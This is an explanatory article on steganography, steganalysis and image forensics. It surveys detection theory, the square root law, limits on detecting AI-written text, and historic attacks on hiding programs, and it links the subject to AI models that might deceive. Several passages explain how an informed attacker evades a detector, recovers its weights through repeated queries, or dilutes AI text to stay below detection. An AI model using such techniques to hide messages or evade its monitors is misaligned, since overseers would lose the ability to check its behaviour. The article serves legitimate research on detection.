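# Do detectors ever durably beat generators? Evidence from steganalysis and image forensics

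## What is the contest between detectors and generators, and what would count as winning it?

Steganography is hiding a message inside an ordinary file, such as a photograph, so that nobody who sees the file suspects it is there. Steganalysis is the attempt to detect such messages. In the related field of image forensics, investigators examine a picture to find out which camera took it, whether somebody altered it and whether a computer generated it.

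In steganalysis and image forensics, a detector faces a generator. The detector is a procedure that decides whether an object belongs to a suspect class, using the object itself and sometimes extra information. The generator produced the object, and may be a person with a message to hide, a forger, an image model or a language model. Researchers have worked on both sides since the 1990s. Their results bear on whether a detector that works today will keep working once the other side adapts to it, a question that now arises about AI-generated pictures and text, and about AI models that may deceive their users.

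### The prisoners' problem

Most modern work on steganography starts from a puzzle that the American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but a warden, Willie, reads every message between them. If he finds anything in cipher, he will put them in solitary confinement, so their letters must look innocent and still carry the plan. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) describes the story as a ruse to draw academics' attention to a problem that was classified at the time, the verification of nuclear arms treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report facts such as the number of missiles without revealing their location. Each government therefore had to work out how the other's equipment might smuggle extra data past its inspectors.

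Unlike encryption, which hides only the content of a message, steganography has to hide that the message exists, so Willie can win without reading it. *Information Forensics and Security*, a review of 25 years of research (Barni, Campisi and colleagues, 2023), states the usual rule that a steganographic method counts as broken once somebody detects its use. Researchers call the innocent file the cover and the file with a message inside it the stego object. The payload is the length of the message in bits, and the embedding rate is the payload divided by the number of pixels, or other values, that can carry it.

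Willie also knows how Alice hides her messages. Steganographers took this assumption from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a cipher's security should depend only on a secret key, because the enemy should be assumed to know the method. In steganography, the key might determine which pixels of a picture carry the message. A scheme that is secure only while its method is unknown fails this standard.

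Some wardens also alter the messages they pass on. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram and received the reply "is father dead or deceased?" Steganalysis mostly concerns wardens who inspect messages without changing them.

### The questions of image forensics

Analysts have examined photographs and recordings as evidence since the 1980s, but according to Barni and colleagues, a research field formed only in the late 1990s, when personal digital devices spread. Its first two tasks were to identify the source of a picture, such as the camera that took it, and to verify that the picture was authentic, or find the altered area if it was not. Synthetic media added another task. The first deepfake video, in which a neural network produces a convincing likeness of a real person, appeared in autumn 2017, and tools for making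 whole images from scratch soon followed.

Steganalysis and image forensics share many methods, and each has borrowed from the other. Checking a picture for slight changes that point to a hidden message is itself a forensic task. The winning entries in a 2013 image forensics competition relied on large sets of image statistics that steganalysts had developed. But Willie knows Alice's method, while a forensic examiner often has a single picture with an unknown history, which a social network may have shrunk and recompressed.

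### How a computer stores a picture

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In a greyscale image, each pixel is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), which the computer writes as eight binary digits. A colour image has three such numbers per pixel. The last digit of each number is called the least significant bit because flipping it changes the value by only 1. For example, flipping it changes a pixel's brightness from 150 (10010110) to 151 (10010111), a difference no viewer can see.

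The simplest hiding programs overwrite these last digits with the bits of the message. At an embedding rate of one bit per pixel, an image of 512 by 512 pixels can hold 262,144 bits, which is about 32 kilobytes, or some five thousand words of plain text. Anderson and Petitcolas judged in 1998 that such a message may be invisible to the eye but is trivial for an alert third party to detect and remove.

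Most photographs are JPEG files, which store rounded coefficients instead of pixel values. JPEG software first cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, then uses a formula called the discrete cosine transform to turn the 64 values in each block into 64 coefficients. The first coefficient gives the block's overall brightness, and the others give the strength of finer and finer patterns in it. These steps lose almost nothing. The loss comes from quantisation, which the JPEG standard (ISO/IEC, 1993) defines as dividing each coefficient S by a step size Q and rounding to the nearest integer.

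stored value = round(S / Q)

If a coefficient is 37 and the step is 10, the software stores 4. A program that opens the file multiplies 4 by 10 and gets 40, and the original 37 can't be recovered from the file. The software uses larger steps for most of the fine patterns, which the eye is less sensitive to, so many of their coefficients round to zero and the file shrinks.

This rounding leaves the coefficients of a JPEG image at multiples of the step size. If somebody edits the picture and saves it again with different step sizes, traces of the original multiples can survive, and examiners look for them. People who hide messages in JPEG files usually make small changes to the rounded coefficients, and each change spreads faintly over all 64 pixels of its block.

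### How to score a detector

A detector usually gives each object a score, and its user picks a threshold above which the detector flags an object. A false alarm is an innocent object that the detector flags, and a miss is an object that it should have flagged but didn't. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate.

Researchers can summarize this trade-off with one number. Steganalysts often report the detection error, which is the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate at the threshold that minimizes that average. It is 50% for a detector that guesses and 0% for a perfect one. Researchers studying AI-generated images and text more often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen suspect object scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has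 an AUC of 1.

A detector can have a good AUC and a low detection error and still be useless in practice. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 stego images and 1,000 innocent photographs. Every stego image scores 80. Of the innocent photographs, 900 score below 20, but the other 100 score above 90 because they show gravel and grass, whose natural roughness resembles hidden data. A random stego image then outscores a random innocent one nine times in ten, so the AUC is 0.90. With the threshold at 50, the detector catches every stego image and flags 10% of the innocent ones, for a detection error of 5%. But if the user can accept false alarms on at most 1% of innocent photographs, the threshold has to rise above 90, and the detector misses every stego image.

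Real detectors show a milder form of the same problem. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested detectors of AI-written text and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts. On human writing that a language model had reworded, the detector FastDetectGPT reached an AUC of 0.874 but caught only 30.8% of the texts. The two measures can also rank detectors differently. On text that came straight from a language model, FastDetectGPT had a slightly higher AUC than another detector, Binoculars (0.990 against 0.983), but caught slightly fewer texts (91.2% against 93.5%).

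AUC also doesn't show how well a detector works at a particular threshold. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) assembled 1.43 million real images and synthetic images from 42 models, then ran detectors they had retrained on part of the collection. On the hardest subset, LASTED had an AUC of 0.81 but caught only 12% of the synthetic images at its default threshold, because it scored almost all images, real and synthetic, below the cut-off. EFFORT flagged more than half of the real photographs. A user could catch more synthetic images by moving LASTED's threshold, but this would require sample images like those the detector will be used on, and it would cause more false alarms.

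The most informative single figure for a detector is its catch rate at a stated false-alarm rate. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a proposal for judging AI use in academic publishing, recommends reporting this figure along with the assumed share of violators, because a detector that looks accurate can accuse more innocent people than guilty ones when violations are rare.

### What a durable win requires

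A detector has won durably if it still works years later, at a usable false-alarm rate, against a generator built with knowledge of how the detector works. Each condition rules out results that would otherwise count as wins.

Alice cannot revise a file she has already sent, so a warden who keeps a copy can return to it with better tools. Anderson and Petitcolas raised a related worry that a pirate might use the technology of 2047 to attack the copyright mark in a 1997 music recording. But Alice can choose a new method for her next message. A detector can therefore beat one hiding program permanently while that program's users move to another, so anyone who claims a durable victory has to specify what the detector has beaten.

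How low the false-alarm rate must be depends on the job. A platform that screens ten million innocent pictures a day at a 1% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag 100,000 of them. A court expert may examine a single photograph, but a mistake can send someone to prison. Academic steganalysts long paid little attention to such uses. According to *Moving Steganography and Steganalysis from the Laboratory into the Real World*, a position paper from within the field, most published results apply "in laboratory conditions". In *Toward Reliable JPEG Steganalysis (at QF100)*, Levecque, Klein and colleagues instead prescribe a false-alarm rate, which may be very small, and then detect as many stego images as that rate allows.

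The hardest condition to meet is that the detector works against an informed opponent. Barni and colleagues report that researchers who had worked on watermarks, the hidden marks that identify a file's owner or origin, had learned by about 2010 that "security is not robustness". A detector can be robust, meaning that it copes with accidents such as recompression and noise, without being secure against somebody who has studied it and wants it to fail.

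Their simplest example shows how much knowledge is worth to an attacker. Take a detector that multiplies each measurement x of an object by a weight w, adds up the results and flags the object if the total exceeds a threshold T:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker who knows the weights can compute the smallest change that escapes detection. The change is in the direction opposite the weight vector w, and its size is just over (score − T) / ‖w‖, where T is the detection threshold and ‖w‖ is the length of w. For example, if the weights are 3 and 4, ‖w‖ is 5, so an object that scores 30 against a threshold of 20 needs a change of just over 2 units. An attacker who doesn't know the weights has to add random noise, which damages the object more on average and may not work.

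Keeping a detector's weights secret offers limited protection if the attacker has oracle access, meaning they can submit objects and see the verdicts. The attacker can repeatedly halve the distance between an object that passes and one that doesn't until they find a point on the decision boundary. For a detector with n weights, n such points are enough to work out all the weights. This is harder, but still possible, with more complicated detectors.

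In a fair test, the generator knows the detector's method, but the detector may keep a secret key. This is Kerckhoffs's rule applied in the other direction. Barni and colleagues consider it too pessimistic in some settings to assume that the attacker knows everything, and cryptographic practice allows the defender a secret key. Tests should include people who know the detector's method even where nobody expects sophisticated attacks. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* asks for trials in which the writer knows that a detector is running and takes easy steps to defeat it.

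Many results fall short of this standard but are still useful. A detector that works until the generator's next revision has a temporary lead, which may be enough for an investigator with a deadline. In a stalemate, both sides keep improving but neither gains a decisive advantage. For example, Alice can send short messages safely but not long ones, or Willie does better than guessing but never well enough to act on an alarm. The result most easily mistaken for a durable win is success against an opponent who never tried to evade detection. Such success can last for years but can end as soon as somebody has a reason to try.

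### Hiding and looking good

That last possibility matters because steganalysis and image forensics face different opponents. The whole purpose of a steganographic method is to avoid detection, and its designers test it against the best detectors they can find. People who retouch photographs mostly want the images to look right, as do the developers of most image generators.

*Identification of Image Operations Based on Steganalytic Features* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2015) compared how much data hiding and ordinary editing alter an image, using 10,000 photographs. Two adaptive hiding methods, which place their changes where an image is already rough and hard to model, altered about 9% and 10% of the pixels, each by a single brightness level, even at a high embedding rate. Ordinary operations such as sharpening, filtering and JPEG compression altered more than 68% of pixels on average, usually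 by much more than one level. Processing meant to fool forensic tests also altered far more pixels than the hiding methods did. In one sample picture, JPEG compression changed 77% of the pixels, and a published method for disguising the compression changed 94%. The number of altered pixels is only a rough guide to how easily the changes can be detected, but the difference explains why statistics that steganalysts designed for the fainter signal also worked well on edited photographs.

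Fully synthetic images have no original to compare them with, but for them too, looking convincing is different from being undetectable. Gushchin and colleagues ranked image models by how often automated judges of picture quality preferred their output, then compared that ranking with how well detectors did. The top-ranked model, HiDream-I1-Full, was fairly easy to detect, with an average AUC of 0.83. Among the seven open models in their most difficult subset, Kandinsky-5 was the hardest to detect, at 0.61, but ranked fourth for quality. A detector's high score against models built only for quality therefore doesn't show how well it would do against a model built to evade it.

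## What does theory say about who should win?

Experiments can compare only the detectors and generators that people have built. If statisticians know how often an innocent source and a suspect source each produce a given object, they can also calculate how well the best possible detector would do. Its performance depends mainly on how different the two sources are and how much material it can examine.

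### The best possible detector

Suppose that Willie knows the probability P(x) that an innocent Alice would send a file x, and the probability Q(x) that she would send it if she were hiding messages. The likelihood ratio for that file is

L(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

and a likelihood ratio test flags every file whose ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

For example, suppose Alice has only four pictures. When she is innocent, she sends the beach 40% of the time, the street 30%, the forest 20% and the gravel 10%. When she is hiding messages, she sends the beach 30% of the time, the gravel 20%, and the street and the forest as often as before. The likelihood ratio is 0.75 for the beach, 1 for the street and the forest, and 2 for the gravel. If Willie flags only the gravel, his false-alarm rate is 10% and he catches 20% of the stego pictures.

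No other rule with a 10% false-alarm rate catches more, because Willie gains two percentage points of catches for each point of false alarms when he flags gravel, and one or less when he flags any other picture. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general result in 1933. For any pair of known distributions, no test has a higher catch rate than the likelihood ratio test at the same false-alarm rate.

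How well this test does depends on the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of objects. In the example, the largest difference is the 10 percentage points for gravel, so TV is 0.1. For every detector,

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV

Willie's rule reaches this limit exactly, with 10% false alarms and 80% misses. His detection error is 45%, and no other method or additional computing power can reduce it.

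### Security that no detector can break

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring the security of a hiding method with another quantity, the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

The sum covers every possible file. Cachin calls a method ε-secure if the divergence is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero, which happens only when P and Q are identical. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so looking at the file doesn't help Willie.

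KL divergence is harder to interpret than total variation distance but easier to calculate with, because it adds up: if one file has a divergence of 0.01, a hundred independent files have a divergence of 1. It also limits the other quantity. With natural logarithms,

TV ≤ √(D / 2)

In the four-picture example, D is about 0.046, so TV can be at most 0.15. Its actual value is 0.10.

Alice can achieve perfect security if she knows the exact distribution of innocent files. She does this by running data compression in reverse. An ideal compression program turns typical files into random-looking bits. Alice encrypts her message so that it looks random, then decompresses it into a typical file. Bob compresses the file to recover the encrypted message. Working systems now apply this principle to the output of generative models, though Alice still needs an innocent reason to send such output.

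Rainer Böhme, a computer scientist, calls a source artificial if its distribution is known and empirical if people can only sample it. Photographs are empirical because nobody can write down the probability of every picture a camera might take, but Alice can take more pictures. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) proved that, under certain assumptions, sampling is enough to hide messages securely.

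Their guarantee is weaker than Cachin's because it covers only wardens with realistic computing power. It requires that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, though nobody has proved it. Alice must also be able to draw fresh files from exactly the distribution her innocent messages would follow, given everything she has sent before, and those files must be unpredictable enough to carry information.

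The method needs no changes to any file. Alice and Bob share the key to a function that turns each file into a short string of bits, which looks random to anyone without the key. To send 10 bits, Alice keeps taking photographs until the function turns one of them into those 10 bits, then sends that photograph. About one photograph in 1,024 matches. Anderson and Petitcolas had described a similar scheme in 1998, but didn't know what would make it secure.

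Each extra bit doubles the work, so sending 20 bits in one photograph would take about a million attempts. In a later journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford showed that a method meant to work on every kind of channel can't avoid this doubling. They built a channel whose innocent files are all points on a secret curve, too complicated for Alice to work out from the files she has sampled. If she makes up a new file, it will almost certainly not be on the curve, and Willie can draw enough samples of his own to notice. She therefore has to send one of the files she already has, and a choice among 1,024 files conveys only 10 bits.

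The three researchers consider the sampling assumption the weakest point of their constructions. If the innocent source is a person writing letters, the thousandth letter is unlikely to be independent of the first, and a real warden could exploit that dependence.

### The square root law

Most hiding programs make small changes to an existing image instead of selecting or generating covers in this way, and those changes shift the image's statistics slightly. Filler calls such programs imperfect stegosystems in a doctoral dissertation. Theorists have proved that these systems obey a square root law, meaning that at a fixed risk of detection, the payload Alice can hide grows only with the square root of the number of pixels.

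The law follows from how the KL divergence behaves when Alice changes very little. Let β be the embedding rate, and consider the divergence that embedding causes in a single pixel. At β = 0 it is zero. Since a divergence can't be negative, zero is also its lowest value, so the curve is flat at that point. For small rates the divergence therefore grows with the square of β:

divergence per pixel ≈ ½ β² I

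Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the pixel's statistics are to embedding. If the pixels are independent, the divergence for n of them is

D ≈ (n / 2) β² I

To keep D below a fixed limit, Alice has to keep β below √(2D / (nI)). Her payload is β times n, so it can be at most √(2Dn / I).

Suppose Alice wants Willie's detection error to be at least 45%, which means a TV of at most 0.1. A divergence of 0.02 is low enough to guarantee this. If the Fisher information is 0.0001, she can hide 20,000 bits in an image of one million pixels, an embedding rate of 2%:

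D ≈ (1,000,000 / 2) × 0.02² × 0.0001 = 0.02

In an image of four million pixels, she can hide 40,000 bits at the same risk. The image is four times as large but the payload only doubles, so the embedding rate falls to 1%. If she kept the rate at 2% and hid 80,000 bits, the divergence would rise to 0.08, and the detection error she could guarantee would fall to 40%.

The law also applies to a series of images. If 20,000 bits are safe in one image, a total of 200,000 are safe across a hundred similar images, or 2,000 in each. The longer Alice and Bob intend to correspond, the less she can put in each file. If she keeps the same rate for every file, Willie will eventually be almost certain that she is hiding something, even if he can't tell which files carry a message.

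Who wins depends on the total divergence, so a small average can be misleading. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, criticise Cachin for calling a method perfectly secure on long sequences if the divergence divided by the length tends to zero. If Alice's embedding rate falls as 1/n^¼, the divergence per pixel tends to zero, but the total still grows as √n and Willie's error rate tends to zero.

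The derivation above treats pixels as independent, but neighbouring pixels in real images depend on each other. El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, reached the same square root law with a model that includes this dependence. They also calculated the size of the safe payload, which the law alone doesn't give, and found that it was much smaller than the payloads of practical hiding methods. They attribute this to their assumption of an ideal detector, which may not exist yet. Alice may therefore be able to hide payloads that today's detectors miss but a better one would catch.

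### When longer messages are safe

Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, advise taking results of this kind "with a pinch of salt" because they depend on the model. In some models, the safe payload is larger by a factor of log n because Alice's choice of which pixels to change also carries information. In others, it grows in proportion to n.

With perfect security, the hidden message can grow in proportion to the cover, because there is no divergence between the cover and stego distributions to accumulate. Wang and Moulin designed codes that achieve this when Alice knows the cover distribution and the cover's symbols are independent. Their codes keep the number of symbols of each value unchanged, and a secret key shuffles the positions the code uses. Every ordering of the same independent symbols is equally likely, so the result has exactly the same distribution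 as an innocent cover.

Alice can also send more if Willie is unsure how noisy the lines are. Che and colleagues studied a case where Alice either stays silent or transmits over a noisy line, while Willie listens over an even noisier one. If everyone knows the noise levels, Alice can safely send about √n bits in n uses of the line. If Willie knows only a range for the noise, he can't tell a weak signal from slightly more noise than he expected, and Alice can safely send a number of bits proportional to n.

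Alice loses this advantage if Willie can measure the noise while she is silent. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) restores it by adding a jammer, a transmitter that changes its power at random from one time slot to the next. Willie then can't use measurements from other slots to predict the noise in the current one. Alice can again send an amount of data proportional to n, even against the best possible detector, and the jammer doesn't need to know when she is transmitting. Willie's evidence builds up only if he knows accurately what innocent traffic looks like at the moment he is testing.

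### Limits on detecting AI-written text

The limits on Willie's detector apply to any two sources, including human writers and a language model. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used them to derive a ceiling on the AUC. Since false alarms and misses add up to at least 1 − TV, the catch rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV, and it can't exceed 100%. Averaging this highest possible catch rate over all false-alarm rates gives

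AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV² / 2

| Total variation distance | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible catch rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

Plagiarism accusations might require a detector that catches 90% of AI texts at a 1% false-alarm rate. This is possible only if the distributions of AI and human texts barely overlap.

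The formula doesn't show how large the distance is for real models. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it shrinks as models improve, making detection harder. They first trained small neural networks on artificial three-word texts, for which they could calculate the distance exactly, and found that larger networks came closer to the source. They then compared four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with the kind of web text it had learned from. There were far too many possible texts to compare directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. The estimated distance fell as the models grew.

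The evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Sorting words into five groups discards most of what might distinguish a model's writing from a person's, so the distance could shrink on this measure while remaining large overall. Chatbot developers also don't aim mainly to imitate human prose, just as developers of image models don't aim to evade detectors. The argument is stronger when someone trains a model specifically to imitate a particular person or group, a case Sadasivan and colleagues also consider.

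Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but object to applying it to a single text. An investigator who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent, the total variation distance between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as they grow, provided the two sources differ at all. For a distance δ between single texts and a target AUC of a, Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of texts needed on the order of

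(1 / δ²) × log (1 / (1 − a))

If a model's output comes ten times closer to human writing, the investigator may need a hundred times as many texts. Fewer are enough if the model produces a pattern that no human writer does, because a single instance then identifies the text as machine-written. In one of the team's experiments, giving a simple detector two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97.

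### Why both results depend on the amount of evidence

In both the square root law and this reply, a small bias becomes easier to detect as the sample grows, as it does with coin tosses. Suppose one coin lands heads 50% of the time and another 51%. After n tosses, the second coin produces about 0.01n extra heads, while chance typically shifts the count by about 0.5√n. After 100 tosses, that is one extra head against a typical fluctuation of five, so the coins are almost impossible to tell apart. After 10,000 tosses, it is 100 extra heads against a fluctuation of 50, and after a million, 10,000 against 500.

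Over n observations, the total difference grows in proportion to n and the random fluctuation only in proportion to √n, so a fixed difference of δ per observation becomes detectable once n is well above 1/δ². Chakraborty and colleagues hold the difference per observation fixed as the evidence grows, so the detector eventually wins. Alice instead reduces it in proportion to 1/√n, so Willie never gets closer to certainty.

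Somebody who posts AI-written text can do the same by mixing it with their own writing. Under the assumptions of the square root law, if 20 AI-written posts among 1,000 are safe from detection, then 40 among 4,000 are equally safe. Chakraborty and colleagues' reply therefore works best against an account that posts only AI-written text.

A teacher with one essay is in a worse position than an investigator with an account's full history. Even in a long essay, sentences on one topic partly repeat the same evidence, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that this dependence increases the number of sentences needed for detection.

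More text can even make detection worse if the detector relies on wrong assumptions about human writing. Suppose an honest coin lands heads 51% of the time, but the examiner believes that all honest coins land heads exactly half the time. The more the examiner tosses it, the surer they become that it is the suspect coin. Similarly, when a person's style resembles a model's, a detector that compares them with the average writer can become more likely to flag them wrongly as it processes more of their text.

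### When each side anticipates the other

In the results so far, one side responds to a known opponent. Game theory covers cases where each side chooses its strategy while anticipating the other's.

In *The Source Identification Game* (2013), Mauro Barni and Benedetta Tondi modelled image forensics as a game between a forger and an examiner. The forger takes material from one source and alters it to look like material from another, within a limit on the total alteration. The examiner must keep false alarms very rare and looks only at how often each value occurs. Barni and Tondi found that for long sequences, the examiner's best strategy is the same whatever the forger does. The examiner measures the KL divergence between the observed frequencies and those of the genuine source, and rejects the object if the divergence is too large. The forger's best reply is to make that divergence as small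 as the alteration limit allows.

Who wins then depends on how much the forger may alter. Suppose a genuine source produces 50% ones and 50% zeros, while the forger's material has 30% ones. A forger who may alter 20% of the symbols can turn enough zeros into ones to match the genuine frequencies, and no amount of material will help the examiner. A forger who may alter only 10% can reach only 40% ones, and the examiner will detect the remaining 10-point difference given enough material.

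In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Content-Adaptive Steganography* (2012), Pascal Schöttle and Rainer Böhme examined the common advice to hide messages by making changes where they are hardest to detect. They pointed out that Willie can often work out where those places are and concentrate on them, so Alice does better to choose places at random, favoring those where changes are harder to detect.

For example, suppose Alice hides a message in either the sky or the gravel of a picture, and Willie has time to test only one of them. If he tests the right place, he finds the message 90% of the time in the sky and 30% of the time in the gravel. If Willie moves last and knows Alice's choice, she should choose the gravel, where he catches her 30% of the time. If Alice moves last and knows where he will look, she uses the other place and he never catches her.

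If neither knows the other's choice, Alice should use the gravel three times out of four. Willie then catches her 22.5% of the time wherever he looks, so learning her odds doesn't help him. He can guarantee himself the same 22.5% by testing the gravel three times out of four, even if Alice knows his odds. Both sides still benefit greatly from keeping their next random choice secret.

In real contests, either side may move last. If a company releases a detector with fixed rules, the generator's designers move last, because they can test their output against it before they send anything. The detecting side moves last when it re-examines old files with a newer detector.

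## Why were the first hiding programs beaten for good?

Most hiding programs of the 1990s used least-significant-bit (LSB) replacement, which overwrites the last binary digit of pixel values with bits of the message. Their designers assumed those digits were random noise, so nobody would notice the change. By 2003, detectors could recognise these images and estimate the hidden message's length. The method has remained detectable because the flaw is in how it changes pixel values.

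### Closed pairs

Overwriting the last binary digit of a pixel's brightness value can only raise an even value by 1 or lower an odd value by 1. A pixel of 150 may become 151, and vice versa, but neither can become 149 or 152. Overwriting therefore splits the 256 brightness levels into 128 closed pairs. An encrypted message has about as many ones as zeros, so the two values in each pair become about equally common as the message fills the image.

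Andreas Westfeld and Andreas Pfitzmann, of the Technical University of Dresden, turned this into a test in 1999. Their chi-square attack calculates one term for each pair:

term = (count of the even value − average of the two counts)² / average of the two counts

Suppose 140 pixels have the value 150 and 60 have the value 151. The two counts average 100, so the term is 40² / 100 = 16. A message that fills half the pixels changes about a quarter of them, since half of the overwritten digits are already right. The counts move to about 120 and 80, and the term falls to about 4. A message that fills every pixel brings both counts to about 100 and the term to about zero. Willie adds up the terms for all the pairs and becomes suspicious if the total is unusually small.

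The test detects pairs that are already even, so it works poorly on half-full images. Hiding a message might cut a term from 16 to 4, but Willie can't see the change without the original image. If a program fills the image from the top, he can test the first rows on their own, where every pixel carries a message bit. But most tools on the Internet used a secret key to scatter the message, according to DDE, a data-hiding laboratory at Binghamton University. The chi-square attack then works only if the message has nearly as many bits as the image has pixels. Westfeld later improved the attack to detect about 0.2 bits per pixel in colour images.

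### Estimating the length of a scattered message

Counts of single values ignore where the pixels are. RS analysis, introduced in *Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images* (Fridrich, Goljan and Du, 2001), uses the fact that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. It divides the image into small groups, such as four pixels in a row, and measures each group's roughness by adding up the differences between neighbours. It then flips the last digit of some of the pixels and measures again. A group is regular if flipping makes it rougher and singular if flipping makes it smoother. Flipping adds noise, so a photograph with no hidden message has more regular groups than singular ones.

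The method then repeats the count with a shifted flip, which swaps 149 with 150 and 151 with 152, instead of 150 with 151. For example, the pixels 39, 38, 40 and 41 have a roughness of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. An ordinary flip of the first and third pixels gives 38, 38, 41 and 41, with a roughness of 3, so the group is singular. A shifted flip of the same pixels gives 40, 38, 39 and 41, with a roughness of 5, so the group is now regular. Across a whole photograph with no hidden message, the two flips give nearly the same numbers of regular and singular groups, because there is no natural reason for the two ways of pairing brightness levels to differ.

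A hidden message upsets this balance. If embedding changed a pixel from 38 to 39, an ordinary flip changes it back to 38, while a shifted flip changes it to 40. So ordinary flips remove some of the noise that embedding added, and shifted flips add more. As the message grows, regular and singular groups become equally common under the ordinary flip, but the gap between them widens under the shifted one.

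To estimate the message's length, Willie needs a second measurement. A message that occupies a share p of the pixels changes about p/2 of them, so if Willie flips the last digit of every pixel, he gets an image in which about 1 − p/2 are changed. He counts the groups in both images, draws curves through the results and extends them back to the point where the two flips agree. That point represents the image before embedding, and its distance from the suspect image gives p.

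Fridrich and colleagues tried this on 331 greyscale images with no hidden message, and the estimates varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5% of the pixels. They also tested three programs, Steganos, S-Tools and Hide4PGP, with a message that filled 5% of a camera photograph's capacity. The message changed about 2.5% of the pixel values, and the estimates ranged from 2.4% to 2.9%. The method was less accurate on a small scanned photograph. It estimated about 2.5% for the original scan, and between 10% and 14% when a message had changed 10% of the values.

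For good scans and camera images, the team put the safe limit at 0.005 bits per pixel. At that limit, a 512 by 512 pixel picture could hold about 1,300 bits, or some 160 characters of plain text, instead of 262,144 bits.

*Detection of LSB Steganography via Sample Pair Analysis* (Dumitrescu, Wu and Wang, 2003) reached the same result with pairs of neighbouring pixels and proved why RS analysis works. When two neighbours in an image with no hidden message differ by an odd number, the larger value is equally likely to be odd or even. LSB replacement breaks this symmetry. Many neighbours in a photograph are equal, such as 150 and 150. Replacement can only change a 150 to 151, so changing one of them gives 150 and 151, where the odd value is larger, and never 149 and 150.

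Suppose a photograph has 1,000 pairs of neighbouring pixels with equal values, 600 pairs whose values differ by 2, and 800 pairs whose values differ by 1. Among the 800, the larger value is odd in 400 pairs and even in the other 400. Hiding a message in 10% of the pixels raises the number of pairs where the larger value is odd to about 457 and lowers the number where it is even to about 390. Dumitrescu and colleagues derived a quadratic equation that recovers the message length from counts like these, without the original image.

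On 29 test images, their estimates of message length were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points. When they flagged every image with an estimated length above 1.8%, they missed 11% of the images in which the message filled 3% of the pixels and none in which it filled 5% or more. They also flagged 14% of the innocent images, which is far too many for screening. Willie can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but he would then miss more short messages. The test also used too few images to show how rare false alarms could become.

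Dumitrescu and colleagues also tried to evade detection by hiding messages only where neighbouring pixels differed, so as not to disturb the equal pairs. This hardly helped. The detector missed fewer of the 3% messages than before, and less than 1% of the 5% and 10% messages. The method also left fewer pixels for hiding messages.

### Two programs that repaired the statistics

Other designers moved to JPEG files and tried to protect whatever the known detectors measured. Niels Provos built OutGuess, which changes the last digits of the rounded JPEG coefficients. Provos (2001) explains in *Defending Against Statistical Steganalysis* that the program scatters the message over at most half of the usable coefficients and keeps the rest for corrections. When embedding turns a 2 into a 3, OutGuess looks for an unused 3 elsewhere and turns it into a 2. Once every change has a partner, each value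 occurs exactly as often as in the original, and no test based on such counts can find a difference.

Provos extended the chi-square attack to examine one part of an image after another, which let it detect scattered messages. He then hid a chapter of Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*, compressed to 14,700 bits, in 54 photographs that averaged about 46,000 usable coefficients. The extended attack detected the message when he left out the corrections but not when he included them. He tried to keep the corrections few, in case they distorted statistical properties he didn't know about.

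His caution was justified. In 2002, Fridrich, Goljan and Hogea broke both OutGuess and its rival F5, in *Attacking the OutGuess* and *Breaking the F5 Algorithm* (titles as listed on Binghamton University's *Publications* page). Against OutGuess, they examined the edges of the 8-by-8 blocks. Changing a coefficient slightly alters the pixels across its own block but not those in the next, so pixels on opposite sides of the edge match less well. OutGuess's corrections kept the coefficient counts right but made these mismatches worse, because each correction changed another coefficient.

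Willie can measure the discontinuities in a suspect image, but he doesn't know how strong they were in the original. The three researchers therefore used OutGuess to embed a message of maximum length in the suspect image and measured how much the discontinuities grew. They grow less in an image that already carries a message, because the second message undoes some of the first one's changes. To estimate how much they would have grown in the original, the researchers decompressed the suspect image, cropped it by four pixels, compressed it again and repeated the experiment on this copy. Suppose the discontinuities grow by 1,000 units in the copy, by 600 in a copy that already holds a full message, and by 900 in the suspect image. A full message reduces the growth by 400 units, and the suspect image's message reduces it by 100, so that message is about a quarter of the maximum length.

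Westfeld had designed F5 to avoid closed pairs. When it changes a coefficient, it always moves the value one step towards zero, so 5 becomes 4 and −5 becomes −4. It also makes fewer changes. For example, it can store two message bits in three coefficients by changing at most one of them. The resulting histogram, the table of how often each value occurs, is narrower than the original and has more zeros, but it still looks like the histogram of an ordinary photograph, so the chi-square attack does not detect the message.

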